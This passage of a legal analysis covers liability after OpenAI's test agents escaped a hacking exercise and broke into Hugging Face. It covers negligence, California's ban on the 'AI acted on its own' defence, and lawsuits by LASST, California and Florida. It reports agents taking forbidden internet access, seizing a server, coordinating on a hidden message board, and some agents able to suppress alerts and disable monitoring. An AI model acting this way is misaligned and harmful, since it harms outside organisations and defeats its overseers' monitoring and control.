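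However, the ruling doesn't help Hugging Face prove intent, which is harder in its case than proving access. Perplexity deliberately built a product that visits shops, so Amazon's difficulty was showing that Perplexity itself had accessed anything.

### Negligence and the warnings before July

Most lawyers who have commented on the case expect a civil claim to be for negligence, which does not require intent. Hugging Face would have to prove what a reasonably careful developer would have done, that OpenAI did less, and that this failure caused Hugging Face's loss.

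Weil thought Hugging Face would have difficulty proving that OpenAI failed to take reasonable care. In his view, Hugging Face's best argument was that OpenAI should not have relaxed the models' safeguards. But testing for dangerous abilities has benefits, and relaxing the safeguards may have been reasonable given what OpenAI knew. Developers cannot yet verify that a model will behave as intended, so it is hard to say what reasonable care requires. The defendant also holds most of the evidence. Tokson points out that courts already have a standard of care for product design, but he calls its application here "a bit unwritten".

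Weil was writing within days of OpenAI's admission. The technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August gives a plaintiff much more to work with. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) drew attention to several signals that the company had missed or failed to act on. The main ones, as OpenAI describes them, were these:

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI did at the time |
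|---|---|---|
| Late May | Reached the internet during training and used exposed Hugging Face credentials | An internal team noticed some message-board activity and forbidden internet access |
| 26–27 June | Took administrator control of the package server during ExploitGym | Staff investigated an alert and advised that the test need not stop |
| 4–5 July | Overloaded the server until it failed | Took it offline, revoked credentials and began closing known weaknesses |
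| 7 July | | Restarted its hacking tests |

The decision of 27 June looks most damaging to OpenAI. Its staff had linked the activity to ExploitGym and knew agents were using the server to exchange messages and to reach other parts of the network. OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board or grasp its significance. A plaintiff would answer that a careful company would have passed this information on to them.

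The earlier episodes may also have helped cause the later one. According to OpenAI, the agents that rebuilt the message board on 8 July came from a model trained while the earlier board and the internet access were available. OpenAI also says the guardrails on its public products would have flagged the behaviour as unsafe. A test of hacking ability needs a model that will hack, but that doesn't explain why the monitoring also had to be weaker.

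OpenAI would have a defence. It fixed the weaknesses it knew about and reported one to the server software's maker, and the agents then escaped through another that it says was previously unknown. Hugging Face's software also had flaws, and some of its users had left their credentials in public view, so a court might divide the fault. OpenAI concedes only that some early signals could, with hindsight, have prompted a faster response, and a court is supposed to judge care without hindsight. But the staff who let the June test continue could see the alert at the time. Hugging Face would have a respectable case that OpenAI took too little care.

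The kind of loss Hugging Face suffered may be the larger obstacle. Ramakrishnan's example of an agent that enters a database and destroys nothing is close to what happened here. Hugging Face spent money rebuilding servers, replacing credentials and hiring outside specialists, but it has not reported lasting damage to property. Weil calls the harm compensable. If a court instead followed Ramakrishnan's reading, under which negligence rarely covers purely financial loss, Hugging Face could prove carelessness and still recover little or nothing. The CFAA covers such costs, but only when the access was intentional.

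### Whether the next intrusion is easier to foresee

OpenAI could argue in court that nothing like this had happened before. Calo warns that later defendants won't have that excuse, because it should not be hard to show that such an incident was foreseeable "now that it's begun to happen". Several other companies have since disclosed incidents that could test his point.

Anthropic announced on 30 July that its models had broken into three organisations during testing. The break-ins went back to April, but Anthropic reported them only after OpenAI's admission led it to review its own tests. Courts ask what a defendant knew or ought to have known when it acted, so the date of disclosure can matter more than the date of the break-in. OpenAI could not have known about these break-ins in early July, and they would count as a warning to Anthropic only if somebody there should have spotted them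 sooner.

Meta's model also hacked another company during a cybersecurity test. Meta said that Irregular, an outside firm that runs such tests for it, had misconfigured the test and given the model internet access. This would be a more conventional negligence case than OpenAI's, because the model didn't have to discover an unknown flaw to reach the internet. It would also raise the question of how to divide fault between Meta and Irregular. By late September, Google had made a disclosure that Tucker calls similar.

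These cases support Calo as far as hacking tests go. A developer that now runs such a test knows that an agent with any route to the internet, whether an unknown flaw or a wrong setting, may attack outsiders. OpenAI itself has called the July incident a "warning shot" for the world, and would have trouble explaining that phrase if it happened again. The danger was already partly known in July, as METR had by then documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

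But none of this shows that every kind of harm by an agent is foreseeable. The disclosed break-ins happened during tests, and in several of them the model had instructions to hack something. The warehouse firm would be suing over an agent sent to find storage, and the broker could argue that a hacking test is weak evidence of how an agent will behave in office work. That argument would be harder for the developer to make, since it knows what the same model did in tests.

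A run of similar incidents can help defendants too. If several leading developers tested their models in much the same way, each can say it followed industry custom. US courts treat custom as evidence of reasonable care but not as proof. In *The T.J. Hooper*, a 1932 case about barges lost in a storm, an appeals court held tugboat owners liable for not providing working radios, even though most of the industry didn't provide them either. A court could likewise hold a developer liable for an inadequate sandbox, even if most of the industry used similar ones.

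### Weil's comparison with wild animals

Because fault is so hard to prove, Weil would rather make developers of the most advanced AI strictly liable, as keepers of wild animals are. He sees the intrusion as evidence that a serious risk remains even after reasonable precautions. The agents got out even though OpenAI had trained its models to follow rules against such conduct and had isolated the test.

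Jack Nelson, a security chief and lawyer at the software company Ivanti, also mentioned a tiger when he spoke to Tucker, but in his example the owner was negligent because he forgot to put a lock on the cage. Under Weil's rule, the owner is liable even if the tiger escapes from a locked cage. The August report makes OpenAI look more like Nelson's owner than Weil supposed, so the incident is a weaker example of a risk that care cannot remove. The report does support Weil's complaint about evidence, since the public learned about the June alert because OpenAI chose to publish it.

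Under strict liability, Hugging Face would have needed to prove only that the agents were OpenAI's and caused its loss. It might have been able to prove the agents were OpenAI's without an admission from the company, because it had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. The kind of loss would still be a problem, because strict liability for dangerous activities generally covers physical harm rather than the cost of a clean-up. Weil is also arguing for what the law should become. Tokson reports that some scholars agree with him and others would keep asking whether the developer was careless.

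Negligence and strict liability have one advantage over most AI regulation: they also cover harm from an internal test. Weil notes that most such regulation applies only once a developer deploys a model outside the company.

OpenAI could also afford to pay for the damage from this intrusion, and it regained control. By 29 July it had shut down the research model and the related versions it had found, so it could have obeyed a court order to shut them down. Weil points out that the same escape could have hit critical infrastructure and caused more damage than any developer could pay for. He would cover part of that risk by requiring developers to carry insurance before deploying a model, even internally.

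### When the victim does not sue

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said on 31 July that the company would not take legal action at that time, but he called for some way to hold companies accountable for mistakes that lead to cyberattacks. He explained the decision in a CNN interview, saying that cooperation matters more than confrontation in AI and that a company of about 200 people has neither the resources nor the wish for a long fight with the largest developers.

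Hugging Face also had reasons to stay on good terms with OpenAI. OpenAI had given it access to restricted models to strengthen its defences, and in the announcement of 21 July Delangue had thanked OpenAI for its collaboration. In September Nvidia, a chipmaker whose customers include OpenAI, agreed to buy Hugging Face.

Hugging Face publicly asked OpenAI to provide $100 million worth of computing power for developing better cyber defences, but it did not claim compensation for its own losses. Some reports make the request sound like such a claim. The headline of iXBT's Russian-language account of the CNN interview, *Hugging Face потребовала от OpenAI $100 млн после инцидента с ИИ-атакой* (2026), says that the company demanded $100 million from OpenAI, although the article itself describes the proposal for computing power. Jacobs, in *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack*,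 confirms that Delangue was not asking for cash and that the computing power was for developers and researchers generally. Delangue also asked for full records of what the agents had done. Constantin (2026), in *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI*, reported on 27 July that OpenAI had agreed to neither request. Asked later about the computing power, Delangue would say only that the two sides were having good talks.

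Accountability of this kind depends heavily on the goodwill of the company at fault. OpenAI published a detailed account and let outsiders examine part of the evidence, which is more than many companies do after a breach, but it decided what to release. Delangue had to ask for the agents' records, whereas a plaintiff could have obtained a court order for the relevant records and questioned under oath the staff who let the June test continue.

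Without a lawsuit, no judge decides what reasonable care requires in such a test. Calo's warning to later defendants holds only in part, because further incidents make the harm easier to foresee but don't create a precedent. Developers may also notice that a small company that relies on their models and goodwill is unlikely to sue them, which would weaken liability as a deterrent.

Others could still sue, and the Indian Express lists employees, shareholders, regulators and customers whose data was exposed as possible plaintiffs. The agents took a private file from at least one Hugging Face user's account, so that user may have a claim. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) reports that a nonprofit that was not a victim sued OpenAI in California on 29 September. Its founder told Politico that it was important that "somebody do it", according to California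 Political Review's *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (2026). Hugging Face could also change its mind, since the CFAA gives victims two years to sue.

Public enforcement does not require a victim who is willing to sue, but the intent requirement is an obstacle for prosecutors. A regulator with the power to fine a developer for continuing a test after a serious alert would not have to prove intent, calculate the cost of Hugging Face's clean-up, or wait for the agents to reach anyone else's servers.

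## California's ban on the defence that the AI acted on its own

Under a California statute in force since 1 January 2026, a company whose AI agent breaks into a stranger's computers cannot defend itself in court by saying that the agent decided to do it and nobody at the company did. The statute already applied when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, and a nonprofit now relies on it in a lawsuit against OpenAI.

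### What the statute removes and what it leaves

Under section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" artificial intelligence that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The section defines artificial intelligence as a machine-based system that "varies in its level of autonomy" and infers from its input how to produce outputs that can affect physical or virtual surroundings. The definition sets no minimum level of ability, so it covers a shop's chatbot and would cover a superintelligence.

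Defendants keep any other affirmative defence, including evidence about causation or foreseeability. Under the California Civil Code they can also still present evidence that another person or entity was at fault. If the freight broker's agent had wrecked the warehouse firm's servers in California, the arguments would probably divide as follows:

| What the developer or broker might argue | Does section 1714.46 allow it? |
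|---|---|
| The agent chose to guess the password, and no human did | No |
| The servers had already failed when the agent got in | Yes, this concerns causation |
| Nobody could have expected an agent looking for storage to overwrite basic software | Yes, this concerns foreseeability |
| The other company caused the damage by its carelessness | Yes, this concerns the fault of another entity |
| The agent itself should bear part of the blame | Almost certainly not, because an agent is neither a person nor an entity |

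Legislators were worried about an old tort doctrine that sometimes lets a careless defendant escape liability by showing that an independent force broke the causal chain between the carelessness and the harm. According to an analysis prepared for the California Legislature, a company could treat its own AI as such a force after the AI misdiagnosed a patient or defamed somebody. The Children's Advocacy Institute and the Organization for Social Media Safety sponsored the bill, Assembly Bill 316, which the Assembly passed by 70 votes to 1 in May 2025. Senators amended it in September to clarify which defences and evidence remained available, according to a later analysis for the Legislature. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in October.

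JD Supra's *California Eliminates the "Autonomous AI" Defense* calls the ban "narrow but targeted". The ban does not make developers strictly liable, so the warehouse firm would still have to prove that the developer was careless.

At trial, it may be hard to separate the barred defence from the permitted argument that the harm was unforeseeable. To show that a break-in was unforeseeable, a developer has to describe how the agent went beyond its instructions, and it would have given the same account to support the barred defence. A judge could let the jury hear this evidence on foreseeability and tell them not to treat the agent's independence as an excuse, but jurors may find that distinction difficult.

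Companies can also shift the cost by contract. *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent*, an article by the law firm Dickinson Wright (2026), describes a large AI provider whose terms make business customers "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. The warehouse firm never agreed to such terms, so they could not stop it from suing the developer, but they might leave the broker to pay in the end.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

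Air Canada made the best-known attempt to disown an AI system's answer. In 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, asked the chatbot on the airline's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It told him he could buy a full-price ticket and claim the reduction within 90 days. Another page on the site said the airline did not give the reduction after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay.

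Moffatt took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims. The tribunal understood Air Canada to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. In 2024 it rejected that suggestion because the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and the airline was responsible for everything on the site. The tribunal held that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and awarded Moffatt about C$650 in damages.

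Dickinson Wright expects US courts to reach the same result. The firm points to the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of US law, which treats a computer program as an instrument of the person using it. If the firm is right, the main effect of section 1714.46 is that plaintiffs no longer have to argue a point they would have won anyway.

Moffatt's case was easier than one about a rogue agent. Air Canada had put the chatbot on its website to answer passengers' questions, and the chatbot answered one wrongly, whereas OpenAI did not send its agents to Hugging Face. Moffatt also had to prove only carelessness, but the nonprofit suing OpenAI has chosen a law that requires it to prove knowledge.

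### A lawsuit by a group that was not hacked

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a New York-based nonprofit, sued OpenAI's operating company and the foundation that controls it on 29 September 2026. This appears to be the first public case that seeks to hold an AI developer liable for harm caused by its rogue systems, according to a CNBC report summarised in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026).

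LASST relies on California's Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act (Penal Code section 502). Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) quotes the complaint as alleging that OpenAI "knowingly and without permission" accessed Hugging Face's systems or caused others to access them. LASST also alleges that OpenAI took or used data and introduced a "computer contaminant", the Act's term for malicious code. LASST cites section 1714.46 to stop OpenAI from arguing in its defence that the agents acted on their own.

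Only the owner or lessee of the affected computer or data can sue under Section 502. LASST owns none of Hugging Face's computers and, as California Political Review reports, does not believe that any autonomous agent has hacked LASST itself. It therefore sued under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. A breach of almost any other law can count as an "unlawful" practice, but a private plaintiff must have lost money or property because of the practice.

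LASST claims a loss of staff time. Its employees say they set aside dozens of hours of other work to brief regulators, civil society and the public about the intrusion, and they have given three briefings. The California Supreme Court accepted a similar claim in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), from a doctors' association that had spent staff time responding to an insurer's policy. The court required the spending to serve the organisation's existing mission and to be separate from the cost of preparing the lawsuit.

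OpenAI could reply that LASST exists to explain such dangers, so the briefings were its normal work. LASST's best evidence would be records of the projects its staff dropped. LASST has a better chance in state court than in federal court, because in 2024 the US Supreme Court refused to let groups sue because of money they had spent on advocacy.

The same weakness affects LASST's use of section 1714.46, which applies when AI has allegedly caused "a harm to the plaintiff". The agents broke into Hugging Face, and LASST then decided to hold briefings about it. The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face* quotes the complaint's claim that LASST "suffered harm" because it had to divert resources. A judge who accepted this for standing might still doubt that the agents had caused the harm, a problem Hugging Face would not have if it sued.

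LASST wants an injunction forbidding OpenAI from "knowingly accessing or causing to be accessed" any computer without authorisation, directly or through its agents, and from engaging in unfair business practices. It does not ask for damages, which the Unfair Competition Law does not offer private plaintiffs. LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, told Lotz he hopes an injunction would push OpenAI and the rest of the industry to change how they develop AI.

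OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit" and says it has acted on the incident. Dickinson Wright reports that the company points to its published technical report, its slower pace of development and a model it held back for not meeting safety standards. These steps could help OpenAI argue that an injunction is unnecessary, but they do not show that it complied with the law in July. LASST argues that OpenAI's agents will probably break out again, citing other incidents, including an attack on the software registry RubyGems in May.

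### Whether OpenAI acted "knowingly"

LASST has to prove that OpenAI acted knowingly, and section 1714.46 probably doesn't help it do that. The section bans a defence, but knowledge is an element of the claim, meaning something the plaintiff must prove to win. If the plaintiff fails to prove an element, the defendant wins without needing any defence. When OpenAI says that it did not know its agents were inside Hugging Face, it is denying an element.

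LASST could object that this is the forbidden defence in different words, since OpenAI's staff were unaware of the break-in only because the agents acted on their own. The statute gives the objection some support, because under it a defendant "may not assert" the agent's autonomy at all. But the prohibition concerns what caused the harm, and a company can cause a break-in without knowing about it. If section 1714.46 also established knowledge, every developer whose agent entered someone's computer without permission would count as a knowing intruder. That would be a drastic result for a statute that expressly allows evidence about foreseeability.

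LASST therefore needs another source for the knowledge, possibly the agents' own reasoning. Bot Mutiny reports that the complaint cites agents that recognised their conduct as "out of scope and unethical" and another that called the plan "clearly infrastructure hacking". But if a program is only an instrument, as it is under the Restatement, then unlike an employee it has no knowledge to attribute to its owner. The principle that stops a company from disowning its software also makes it hard to use the software's reasoning against the company.

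The other source is what OpenAI's employees knew. Lotz quotes LASST's allegation that staff caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness". Atkins (2026) reports in *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* that LASST also says OpenAI knew hundreds of agents were out of control. The June alert helps LASST's case because staff learned then that agents were misusing the package server.

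California's Penal Code defines "knowingly" as knowledge of the facts that bring an act within the law, whether or not the person realises the act is illegal. For this claim, the main facts are that the agents were entering someone else's computers and had no permission. Someone could know that the agents were misbehaving without knowing that they were inside Hugging Face. OpenAI says it connected the activity to Hugging Face only on 20 July, a week after the attack ended. The agents had also used exposed Hugging Face credentials in late May, so LASST would want to find out whether the staff who noticed forbidden internet access that month saw where the agents had gone.

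Wilful blindness covers people who avoid learning what they already suspect. In a 2011 patent case, the US Supreme Court held that a defendant is wilfully blind only if they believe a fact is highly probable and take deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. A California court might word the standard differently. On the published evidence, OpenAI's staff looked into the June alert and wrongly decided that the test could continue, which looks more like carelessness than wilful blindness. Internal messages could change that assessment if they showed that somebody had chosen not to investigate.

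LASST also relies on OpenAI's decisions to disable safeguards and to give agents tasks they could not solve as intended. Those decisions may show recklessness, which is a lower legal standard than knowledge.

LASST may do better with its claim that OpenAI's practices were unfair, which does not depend on the hacking law. It argues that OpenAI makes outsiders bear the consequences of its unsafe decisions. California courts have used several tests of unfairness, including one that weighs a practice's harm against its usefulness. A judge could find it unfair to run a hacking test with poor isolation, even if nobody at OpenAI knew where the agents had gone.

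Even if LASST won, the word "knowingly" in its proposed injunction could make the order hard to enforce. If OpenAI's agents escaped again and nobody noticed, the company could say it had not knowingly disobeyed. An order requiring specific precautions, such as cutting every route to the internet during a hacking test, would be easier to enforce because a judge could check whether OpenAI had taken them.

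Section 1714.46 would help Hugging Face more in a negligence claim, where it would not have to prove knowledge. OpenAI could not argue that the agents' own choices broke the chain of causation, but it could still raise its arguments about the unknown flaw and Hugging Face's own security.

### The Attorney General's lawsuit

Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the same two OpenAI entities on 16 November 2026, in San Francisco Superior Court, where LASST had filed its case. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* calls the suit the first by a state over the cyberattacks. The Unfair Competition Law allows the Attorney General to sue on the public's behalf, so Bonta does not need to show that his office lost money.

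International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* describes Bonta's two claims against OpenAI. In the first, under the Unfair Competition Law, he alleges that OpenAI misled people about the safety of its development and testing and allowed agents to enter other organisations' systems without permission. The second is for public nuisance, which in California means a nuisance that affects a whole community or a considerable number of people.

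Bonta uses "knowingly" differently from LASST. His office accuses OpenAI of "knowingly developing and testing" advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, in a statement quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). OpenAI knew how it had set up its tests, since it left out the classifiers on purpose. The state will find it harder to prove that OpenAI knew the remaining safeguards were inadequate, but the June alert is good evidence. The state may still face LASST's difficulty if it relies on section 502 to show that the break-in was unlawful.

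The complaint also addresses foreseeability, which section 1714.46 still lets defendants contest. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the complaint dismisses talk of rogue AI as "science fiction fantasies" and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". Bonta says the attack was one of 80 known incidents. That figure comes from OpenAI, which told his office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. It does not mean there were 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Incidents OpenAI learned about before July would help show that it should have expected the attack. Later ones matter more to whether a court order is needed now. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) adds that OpenAI said in early October it had found internal agents that could suppress alerts and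 disable monitoring.

The nuisance claim is more ambitious. In 2017 a California appeals court upheld a nuisance ruling against former makers of lead paint, who had promoted it for use inside homes while knowing it was hazardous. That precedent helps Bonta, because the court focused on what the companies knew of the hazard and did not ask whether they knew which children it would poison. But lead paint was already on the walls of many homes, whereas much of the danger Bonta describes lies in the future. He argues that a loss of control could threaten any product or service that relies on a computer or the internet. A court may hesitate to call that risk a nuisance before more people have been harmed.

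Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation. According to the complaint, the company answered his subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and withheld the full list of incidents it knew about. OpenAI says it was transparent and answered the office's requests, according to TRT Haber's *California, Hugging Face saldırısı nedeniyle OpenAI'a dava açtı*, which cites the BBC. The dispute matters because the state has few other ways to obtain the facts. KQED pointed out that California's law on the largest AI developers did not require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack.

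The state wants injunctions, the return of money or property gained through unfair competition, the surrender of profits from the alleged misconduct, and civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each of the two entities, the penalties would total only $400,000. Counting each misleading statement to the public could produce a far larger sum. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson by counting its deceptive communications about pelvic mesh implants. The profits may be hard to calculate, because OpenAI attributes most of the attack to a research model that it never meant to sell.

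An injunction could therefore matter more than the money. Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to develop and test its models safely, so a lawsuit about past harm would produce a rule meant to prevent future harm. The judge would have to decide what safe testing involves, perhaps with little guidance from statute, and the order would not bind other developers.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the suit appears to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. But a court can find a whole industry's practice inadequate, as with the tugboats that carried no radios. In September, Bonta said his office was also examining Anthropic, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*. When the suit was first reported, no court had ruled on whether OpenAI broke the law or created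 a nuisance.

### Other official investigations

The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection law, confirmed in September that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible harm to consumers. It can act against unfair or deceptive practices without proving that a company meant to hack anyone.

Fifteen states have jointly demanded answers from OpenAI. *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, Pennsylvania's announcement that it had joined them, says OpenAI "released" an experimental model in July, but the company was only testing it internally. A rule that begins at release would not have covered that test. Florida's Attorney General went further on 28 September, when he asked a court to block OpenAI from developing new models without independent oversight.

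## Florida's suit against OpenAI and Sam Altman personally

Florida's Attorney General, James Uthmeier, is suing both OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. A company is usually liable for what its employees do at work. An executive can be held personally responsible only if a plaintiff or prosecutor proves more than the company's liability, so the case against Altman depends on what he personally decided.

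### What Florida alleges

Uthmeier sued Altman and five OpenAI companies on 1 June 2026 in a state court in Highlands County. Florida was the first state to bring a civil suit against OpenAI and its chief executive, according to Hindustan Times' *How Florida Took the Lead in Battling Big Tech*. The suit predates the attack on Hugging Face and concerns ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot. The Florida Attorney General's Office's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that ChatGPT encouraged suicides, collected children's data without their parents' consent, and advised the gunman who killed two people at Florida State University in 2025. It also alleges that OpenAI advertised ChatGPT as safe and reliable while knowing it was neither.

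The state makes ten claims. Four rely on Florida's consumer protection statute, which allows penalties of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation. A violation counts as wilful if the defendant "knew or should have known" that the conduct was unfair or deceptive, so the state does not have to prove intent to deceive. The other claims are negligence, gross negligence, defective design, failure to warn, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance. Altman is a defendant to all of them except fraudulent misrepresentation.

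The most specific allegation against Altman concerns GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. According to the state, OpenAI learned that Google was about to release a model, moved its own launch to the day before, and cut months of testing to one week. When safety staff demanded more time, "Altman personally overruled them". The state also alleges that Altman told the board in 2022 that a safety panel had approved many features of GPT-4, when it had not approved some of them. It says that in 2023 he told OpenAI's president that the company's lawyers saw no need for a safety review of another model. OpenAI's general counsel replied that he was "confused where sam got that impression".

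Nobody has proved these allegations, and many of them come from press reports, especially a *New Yorker* article. At trial, Florida would need witnesses who saw the events firsthand, such as the safety staff. The complaint also recounts disputes at Altman's earlier companies, which may affect how a jury sees him but don't prove anything about ChatGPT.

Private plaintiffs have also named Altman as a defendant. They include an anonymous woman in California (Doe, 2026, *Plaintiff Jane Doe's Ex Parte Application*) and Elizabeth Mall, who sued in a Florida federal court (*Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial*).

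### The injunction Florida wants

The two sides spent the summer arguing in federal court over whether the case belonged there. Florida called OpenAI's arguments "frivolous" (Mealey's, *Florida Says Negligence Suit Belongs In State Court And OpenAI Knows It*, 2026). In September, a federal judge sent the case back to state court without deciding whether OpenAI had done anything wrong. *Judge Sends Florida’s Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (Mealey's, 2026) gives lack of jurisdiction as the reason.

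On 28 September Uthmeier asked the state court for a temporary injunction. Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models* confirms that he wants it to cover Altman as well as OpenAI. The main orders he requested were these:

- OpenAI must develop no new models without "third-party approved safety guardrails", in the wording given by The Blaze's *OpenAI called its chatbot an 'existential risk.'* (2026).
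- It must keep minors in Florida off ChatGPT, and collect no data from children under 13 without parental consent.
- It must stop misrepresenting how safe, reliable and accurate ChatGPT is.
- ChatGPT must stop using human-like language, such as "I", and stop prolonging conversations to keep users engaged.

Press accounts differ on whether the first order would restrict development or only release. La Nación's *La nueva batalla judicial de Florida con la IA* cites Bloomberg Law, which describes the order as requiring approval before OpenAI launches a model. Only a limit on development would cover internal tests like the one in July. The order would also have to specify who approves the safeguards and by what standard, or OpenAI could pick a lenient reviewer.

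*Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) reports that the motion cites the attacks on Hugging Face and RubyGems, attempts on US government websites, and an agent's access to an Australian Medicare statistics portal. But the June complaint is about what ChatGPT tells its users, not agents that break into computers. Judges usually limit a temporary order to the kind of harm the lawsuit is about, so Florida may have to amend its complaint first. The request to keep minors off ChatGPT fits the existing claims much better.

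Uthmeier also argues in the motion that OpenAI has publicly endorsed such restraint, and that its leaders "have asked the government to tie them to the mast". But an executive can support an industry-wide slowdown without accepting an order that binds only one company. OpenAI replied that it would work with Florida on policies for the whole industry. It also pointed out that it had already paused training its most capable models, according to FOX 13's *Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development*. OpenAI can end that pause whenever it chooses.

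OpenAI says of the shooting that ChatGPT "is not responsible for this terrible crime". In November it asked a federal court to dismiss separate suits by survivors and victims' families, arguing that established law does not recognise their claims (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*). In October, Hindustan Times still described Florida's injunction as only a request.

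Naming Altman adds little to the injunction, because an order against a company normally binds officers who know about it. Naming him matters more for damages and penalties, and would also matter more if he left OpenAI to build models elsewhere.

### Personal participation in the wrong

People who commit a tort at work are liable for it even if their employer is liable too. A chief executive is therefore liable for ordering a harmful act, but not merely for holding the job. In 2008 a Florida appeals court applied the same principle to the state's consumer protection statute, holding that an individual can be liable only if they took a direct part in the improper dealings.

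The GPT-4o allegation fits this rule because it concerns a decision by one person. Florida would still have to show that longer testing would probably have exposed the fault, and that the fault caused the harm. The complaint names five people who used GPT-4o "to devastating effect", and the Florida State gunman is not among them.

A negligence claim against an executive can survive even if no one predicted what the AI system did, as long as the general danger was known. Florida cites OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, which warned that the model might give advice on committing crimes. A case over the Hugging Face attack would be harder to make against Altman than against OpenAI, because a plaintiff would need evidence that he knew about the June alert or approved how the company ran its tests.

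Altman could also argue that Florida's courts have no power over him, since he lives in California. In 1993 the Florida Supreme Court ruled that a woman could not sue a convenience store chain's out-of-state chief executive in Florida for negligence over an attack at one of its stores, because he had acted only for the company and outside the state. This protection does not cover fraud or other intentional misconduct. Florida left Altman out of its fraud claim, which helps his argument, but the state can reply that it does accuse him of deceptive practices.

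### The responsible corporate officer doctrine

Under the responsible corporate officer doctrine, a court can convict an executive who took no part in an offence and did not know about it. The doctrine comes from two US Supreme Court decisions on federal food and drug law. In *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943), the Court upheld the conviction of a drug company's president after it shipped mislabelled and substandard medicines. *United States v. Park* (1975) began when inspectors found rats in a warehouse belonging to Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. They wrote to its president, John Park, and found signs of rodents again when they returned. Park said he had left the matter to staff he trusted. The Court upheld his conviction, for which he was fined $250.

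A prosecutor must prove that the offence happened, that the officer's position gave him the responsibility and authority to prevent or promptly correct it, and that he failed to do so. The officer can defend himself by showing that he was powerless to prevent it.

An unpredicted act by an AI system could satisfy this test. Park had not chosen to have rats in the warehouse, and his conviction did not depend on anyone's intention. But the doctrine only extends an existing offence to the officer, and that offence must require no guilty state of mind. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act requires intent, so Congress would have to create a new offence. Some pending federal bills would add criminal liability. The doctrine also does not help with murder, which requires much more than a responsible position in a company. Uthmeier mentioned murder in April 2026, when he opened a criminal investigation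 into OpenAI over the shooting. "If ChatGPT were a person, it would be facing charges for murder," he said in the Florida Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* (2026).

If a suitable offence existed, an executive prosecuted after his company lost control of a superintelligence would argue that nobody could have stopped it. The prosecutor could reply that he had the authority not to build or run it. A court that accepted this would look at the last point at which he could have prevented the harm, so his claim that the system was uncontrollable would not excuse him. It might even count against him if he had believed it at the time.

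### Directors' duty to oversee known risks

The OpenAI companies are Delaware entities, and Delaware law requires a corporation's directors to oversee it. This is called the Caremark duty, after a 1996 case about a healthcare company that paid about $250 million following an investigation into its payments to doctors. Directors breach the duty if they make no attempt to set up a system for reporting problems to them, or if they have one and consciously ignore what they learn from it. Shareholders must prove bad faith, not just carelessness.

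Such claims usually fail, but in 2019 the Delaware Supreme Court let one proceed against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people. The board had no committee on food safety and no regular process for hearing about it. In a 2023 case about McDonald's, a Delaware judge held that officers also owe a duty of oversight.

Directors would not breach this duty just because an agent unexpectedly broke into a system once. If the June alert never reached OpenAI's board, shareholders would have to show that the board made no real effort to learn of such dangers, since even a good reporting system can fail once. Directors who did nothing after the July attack would have a weaker defense. They might still argue that the duty mainly concerns breaches of law, not business risks, and that a break-in nobody intended was not a crime.

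Victims cannot use this route. Directors owe the duty to the corporation, and when shareholders sue on its behalf, any damages go to the corporation. The allegation that Altman misled the board about safety reviews would fit a shareholder suit better than a consumer suit. Elon Musk, an early backer of OpenAI, did accuse Altman of breaching fiduciary duties, but over the company's move away from its nonprofit mission. He lost in May 2026 because he had sued too late, according to The Media Line's *Federal Jury Dismisses Elon Musk’s $150 Billion Lawsuit Against OpenAI as Untimely*.

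### Disregarding the corporate form

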